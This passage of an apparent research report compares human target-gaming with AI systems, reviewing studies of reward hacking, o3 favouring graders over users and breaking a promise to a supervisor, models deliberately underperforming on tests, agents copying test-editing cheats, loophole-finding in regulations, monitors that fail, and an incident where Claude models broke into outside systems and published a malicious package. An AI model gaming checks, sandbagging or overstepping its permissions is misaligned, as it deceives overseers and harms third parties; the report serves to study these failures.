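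Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed using many different metrics and reviewing them continually. The authors replied that a regulator who has to rank agents consistently must still combine the metrics into one number, so the risk remains, though using varied metrics can reduce it or slow the process down. The results of removing rubric criteria at random fit that reply fairly well, since doing so reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

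### Which behaviors need no strategy

Most of the behaviors on the management scholars' lists can occur in systems without foresight. The matches in this table are this report's own.

| Behavior | Does it need strategy? | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | No | A drug user's brain comes to undervalue food and company |
| Measure fixation | No | A robot arm flips a block over instead of stacking it |
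| Suboptimization | No | A cancer cell multiplies at the expense of the body |
| Misrepresentation | Not for a misleading result, but a lie needs intent | A robot hand only appears to hold a ball |
| Myopia | No | A process that counts only immediate rewards ignores later ones |
| Ossification | No | Human bodies still store fat as if food were uncertain |
| Misinterpretation | No | The error is the regulator's |
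| Threshold effect | Probably not | A pass mark removes any reward for doing better |
| Ratchet effect | Yes, or a process that imitates foresight | Digital organisms hold back during a test |
| Gaming, as Smith defines it | Yes | The definition includes seeking a strategic advantage |

The clearest evidence concerns neglect and measure fixation, the exploitation of the literal measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted features shows that neglect requires only a shared budget and a process that maximizes the metric. For measure fixation, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Turning the block upside down raised that face without any stacking, and was easier to learn. The arm had no notion of stacking, but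 it produced the same kind of result as a hospital manager who employs a "hello nurse" and probably understands what the target was for.

Misrepresentation is less straightforward. The same article describes a simulated hand that was trained on human approval to grasp a ball, but learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding it. The hand didn't need any idea of what the evaluator believed, because approval made the movement more frequent regardless. Someone who saw only the video would call it deception. The video is misleading in the way a false departure time is, but there was no intention to mislead.

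Threshold effects probably need only a pass mark and some disadvantage to exceeding it. Suppose a program breeds designs, discards any that score below 95, and takes longer to copy those with higher scores. Designs that score 95 will gradually replace those that score 98, even though no design is deliberately lowering its score.

Ratchet effects are different because holding back lowers the current score. In the earlier tractor example, 70% of any surplus is added to the next target. A manager who makes 120 tractors in both years gains 12 points in the first year and loses 2 in the second, for a total of 10. A manager who makes 100 and then 120 gains nothing in the first year and 12 points in the second.

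Suppose the manager is replaced by a program that tries production plans at random and keeps whichever scores best. If it scores each year separately, it will make 120 tractors in the first year, because 12 points is more than zero. If it scores the two-year total, it will settle on holding back, because 12 points is more than 10. It finds this plan without predicting the second year's target, provided it runs through the whole two-year cycle often enough and the later penalty counts against the earlier choice.

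*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested them in isolation and removed those that had sped up. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. When he made the inputs vary as they did in the normal environment, some organisms evolved to perform a speed-boosting task only part of the time. One that performed it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards.

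The organisms held back under measurement and benefited later, which seems to need a plan. This isn't strictly a ratchet, because they weren't avoiding a higher target. Evolution could produce this behavior because, over many generations, the organisms that held back during the test survived to have descendants. This also answers part of Bartlett's objection. Natural selection can't anticipate a benefit, but it can favor a sacrifice that has repeatedly benefited the same line of descent.

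The reward model experiments couldn't have produced a ratchet, because each answer was scored once and the metric stayed the same. Gao and colleagues also considered training a new reward model on fresh judgments at regular intervals. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculated that doing this k times would raise the final gold score by βd log k. The metric would then change in response to the policy's past answers, much as a Soviet planner's target changed in response to past output. But if the policy is trained only on the current round's score, it gains nothing by holding back.

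A developer can use the same approach to prevent ratchets in general, by training a program only on the score for the current period, but this makes the program myopic. A factory program trained on each year's output alone isn't rewarded for holding back in the first year, but it also isn't rewarded for stopping the machines for maintenance in December if they won't break down until January.

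## Tests of AI models that reason about how they are scored

Unlike the policies in the reward-model experiments, current language models can at least write about what their scores are for. Developers train them to reason in text before they answer and to work for hours with software tools. During training, a grader, usually an automatic one, scores the result. Some models now discuss that grader in their reasoning. Discussing it doesn't by itself make a model strategic, since the model may not act on any prediction of how the regulator will use the score.

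The outcome also doesn't show whether a model reasoned about how it would be scored. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised researchers, and argue that older learning systems and language models exploit badly specified rewards in much the same way. A model that edits a test so that its code passes may be repeating a trick that training rewarded, or it may have worked out who will check the code and how.

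### Habit, plan and prediction

The simplest possibility is that the model learned a habit in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. If this is only a habit, the model will do it in a project that has no grader, and will probably keep doing it after a user explains that skipped tests are useless.

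A model may instead write out a plan to satisfy the grader and then carry it out. Or its action may depend on a prediction about what the grader rewards or what somebody will do with the score, whether or not it writes the prediction down. These cases can overlap. A model could even write about graders out of habit, if such text tended to come before high scores in training.

| Case | What an observer sees | What happens if the model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else |
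|---|---|---|
| Habit | The same trick in many settings | Nothing |
| Plan | Written reasoning about satisfying the grader | The reasoning changes, but the action may not |
| Prediction | Possibly nothing unusual | The action changes |

The last column suggests an experiment similar to telling a hospital department that nobody will look at next month's figure. But most experiments so far test whether a model can predict what will raise its score. A model can do that without predicting what anyone will do with the score, and only this second kind of prediction meets the definition of strategic.

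### What models write about their graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 paper by OpenAI researchers, includes reasoning from an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 model. This version came from a stage of training that rewarded capability, before any safety training. In one test, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. The model reasoned about which answers would "maximize final reward" and added, "we only care about grade for this conversation". In an impossible coding task, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

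Højmark and colleagues describe an even clearer case from the same training run. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user's request to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

OpenAI also tested the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during this stage of training. The share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about graders or oversight seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with its coding tool, Codex, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

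Written reasoning alone is not reliable evidence of how a model responds to being scored. In the survey test, the model wrote more about oversight and reward as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Models can also act on the grader without writing about it. On tests designed to reveal attention to the grader, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite a monitor of internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

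During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work. OpenAI's researchers noticed this only after extensive reading, and a search for "grader" would have missed it.

Written reasoning can also become a metric. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which a monitor read agents' reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but no longer wrote that they meant to.

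A fall in written reasoning about graders or oversight is hard to interpret. In a test that pushes a model to falsify records, the share of samples with such reasoning fell from 54.9% at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released o3, while misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write its reasoning down. The absence of written reasoning about a grader is therefore very weak evidence that a model ignored it, though a written plan followed by the matching action is fair evidence that the model took the grader into account.

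### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, devised a test for predictions that doesn't rely on what a model writes. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers left out any account of how AI models behave, so the copies would have no behavior to imitate.

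A copy that learned only the grader's preference might follow it to help users, assuming that they shared it. Setting the grader against the leadership removes this ambiguity. The researchers used documents because a model may realize it is being tested when it reads a preference in the prompt. When GPT-5.5 saw an open conflict between grader and user, it recognized the test and sided with the user.

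In the main experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then choose between keeping that promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

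Changing the belief about doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates of broken promises in both conditions. In one run, the late version's reasoning included a prediction that the grader would fail it if the tests failed, and the sentence "This is explicit deception". It used the tool anyway.

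The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents, so it may have assumed all along that finishing the task was what counted.

The researchers repeated the test on four versions of o3 with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training progressed, the models sided more often with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, how often they chose each side changed much less, which makes it unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

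Tests of two other models help to distinguish prediction from habit. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained both on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass by altering the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so a narrow habit of altering them wouldn't explain these increases. The shift was much larger in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5, although an auditor would have caught both altering tests.

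The results for o3 come from one training run, from versions without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The method can't show whether a model sides with the grader for the sake of approval itself or to protect some other aim.

The method also concerns what the grader rewards, not how anyone uses the score afterwards. On the use of scores, OpenAI reports that models have sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests when a high score would count against them. This is the closest machine counterpart to the ratchet effect.

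### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid ran 17 experiments on how agents respond to each other's work, with 20,111 agents in total, counting each working session as one agent. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The rules forbade code written to get around a test. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

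When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's last submission and labeled it accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase mostly to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Later, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

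Later experiments changed one feature at a time.

| Change | Cheating without the change | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat added to the file | 44% | 96% |
| The same, with an older model, gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty (gpt-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabeled | 64% | 21% |

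Agents often wrote that they copied a cheat because the team had accepted it. Vaid considers the label experiments better evidence than these explanations, because models can omit the real causes of their actions from their reasoning. The experiments test whether changing one label changes the behavior, regardless of what the agent wrote.

These agents don't fit neatly into any of the three cases. Agents cheating out of fixed habit wouldn't respond to a label, but agents interested only in acceptance would have little reason to copy a cheat that had just been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration, since it is the only passing code the agent can see. The note about the faulty test supports the permission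 explanation, because the cheat would still have passed and an agent that wanted only a pass had no reason to stop.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

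Vaid's experiments show that exposure to a cheat can cause more cheating, and that it matters whether the checker accepts the cheat. Bevan and Hood claimed that gaming spreads among hospitals, but they had no evidence of this kind. The second finding fits their complaint about the lack of audits in England.

But they describe a different process. Their honest managers learn over several years that they lose out by not gaming, while Vaid's honest agents lost only a label. The change in the agents' behavior was also often short-lived, whereas a hospital that has learned to game a target is unlikely to forget how when the target changes. When the same conversation moved to a new problem with an empty file, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In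 the networks, none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated.

The response also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

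The results suggest that it is better to catch a cheat before anyone accepts it. After a warning from an honest agent, 82% of agents cheated if the checker had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat was unlabeled. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

### Loopholes in real regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would exploit written regulations as readily as it exploits a coding test. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two came from real regulations with loopholes that authorities had later closed. The researchers removed the fixes and checked whether the model found the same loopholes. They invented the other 40 and planted loopholes in them.

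The model's instructions contained the rules, the scoring system and a list of banned strategies, but no request to look for loopholes. The model wrote a plan, and a second model translated it into actions, simulated the consequences and calculated a score. Training then made high-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers' system added that exploit to the list.

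The table compares this training with three methods that made the same number of attempts without training the model. It covers only the real regulations.

| Method | Historical fixes matched by at least one strategy | Strategies that matched a historical fix |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the score | 61% | 91% |
| One large batch of attempts | 54% | 84% |
| Repeated attempts with the growing list of bans | 43% | 79% |
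| Combining and altering earlier strategies | 53% | 79% |

Training helped, but an untrained model had already found more than half the loopholes. Many were public knowledge, so it may have read about them. For a traveler who wanted the cheapest possible flight, for example, the model recommended the well-known trick of buying a "hidden city" ticket, where the passenger gets off at a stopover because the longer journey costs less. Training gave no clear advantage on the invented rules. In the set with fictional worlds, training found 52% of the planted loopholes, while one large batch of attempts found 61%. However, the best model trained on the real rules scored over 15 points higher on the invented rules than a model trained on them directly, probably because it had learned something general about finding loopholes.

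The model in this study wrote plans, but Liu and colleagues found that it couldn't reliably predict which of two plans would score higher. They take this as evidence that it was exploiting the rules and not the simulator's quirks. It also means that a model can write successful plans without being able to predict its own score. Training on the scores partly replaced the foresight that a human strategist would use.

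In longer runs on five of the real regulations, the model kept finding loopholes through 100 rounds of new bans. Some later plans repeated an earlier trick, reworded to comply with the ban. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first success but barely changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

Another language model judged whether a strategy matched a historical fix. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs. However, it may match broad plans too readily, since it matched the airline plan to nine of the ten fixes. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence that the behavior is possible, not as a measure of economic harm. They suggest regulators could use the same training to look for gaps in a rule before it takes effect.

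### An incident inquiry in behavioral terms

Investigators have begun to describe AI failures much as hospital inspectors describe misconduct. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during security exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to find hidden text on a fictional target's computer. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

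In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its September assessment, it kept that explanation of how they became possible but also faulted the models for recklessness, meaning that they pursued the task even when this could cause harm, and for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic also looked for attempts to hide evidence, coordination with other agents and goals beyond the assigned task, and found none.

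The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps.

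Anthropic then edited the transcript and ran the model again from the same point. With stronger signs of a real network at the step where the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%, so its stated belief about its surroundings was a poor guide to what it would do. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

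Some of the behavior looked more like the model continuing what it had already started than making a calculated choice. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns back.

Anthropic concedes that in July it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The company's monitoring software had the same weakness. One monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. The reasoning made the evaluation worse, but nothing suggests that the model wrote it to fool the monitor, so it is too early to call this Wang and Huang's Campbell regime, in which an AI deliberately makes its work harder to evaluate.

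*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classifies failures by mechanism, according to the part of the system that the model exploits: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment. In the survey's description of the evaluator category, the model recognizes that it can manipulate its evaluator. This category therefore depends on what the optimizer knows, as Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial type does.

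### Predicting a machine without pay or a career

Behavior categories become useful for prediction again when a model acts on beliefs about its grader. A regulator can change the model's behavior by giving it new information. In Vaid's experiment, one line about an audit reduced copying without retraining. The same line would not have affected a policy that only adjusts to its score. A developer can also predict where good behavior is likely to fail. If a model keeps promises because it thinks a grader rewards honesty, it may break them when it thinks nobody is grading, even if it does well on tests of honesty.

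Predicting how people respond to a target also depends on knowing their motives, and it's unclear what would take the place of those motives in a machine. Vaid's agents weren't paid for accepted submissions, and having a submission accepted didn't change their models. Goddard and Smith's idea of using long careers to discourage short-term thinking has no obvious equivalent for an agent whose work ends with the conversation. A developer could let agents keep a record of past work, but we don't know whether that would make them more careful or just give them more cheats to copy.

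Whether shame applies to models is a little less clear. Bevan and Hamblin think performance measures work when they can damage reputations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that they were private, compared with 13% otherwise, and describes the effect as small. A person who did this might be embarrassed, but the model may only be reproducing how people write in private.

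Bevan and Hood's four types of provider are also hard to apply, because they assume a fairly stable character. gpt-5.6-luna looks like an honest trier when it works alone, but like a reactive gamer when it sees that a teammate's cheat was accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 comes closest to a saint, since it reported the problem every time without being asked. But that could reflect something like professional ethics, a habit from training, or a belief that graders reward such reports. Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate these explanations, using documents that describe a grader penalizing reports of faulty tests.
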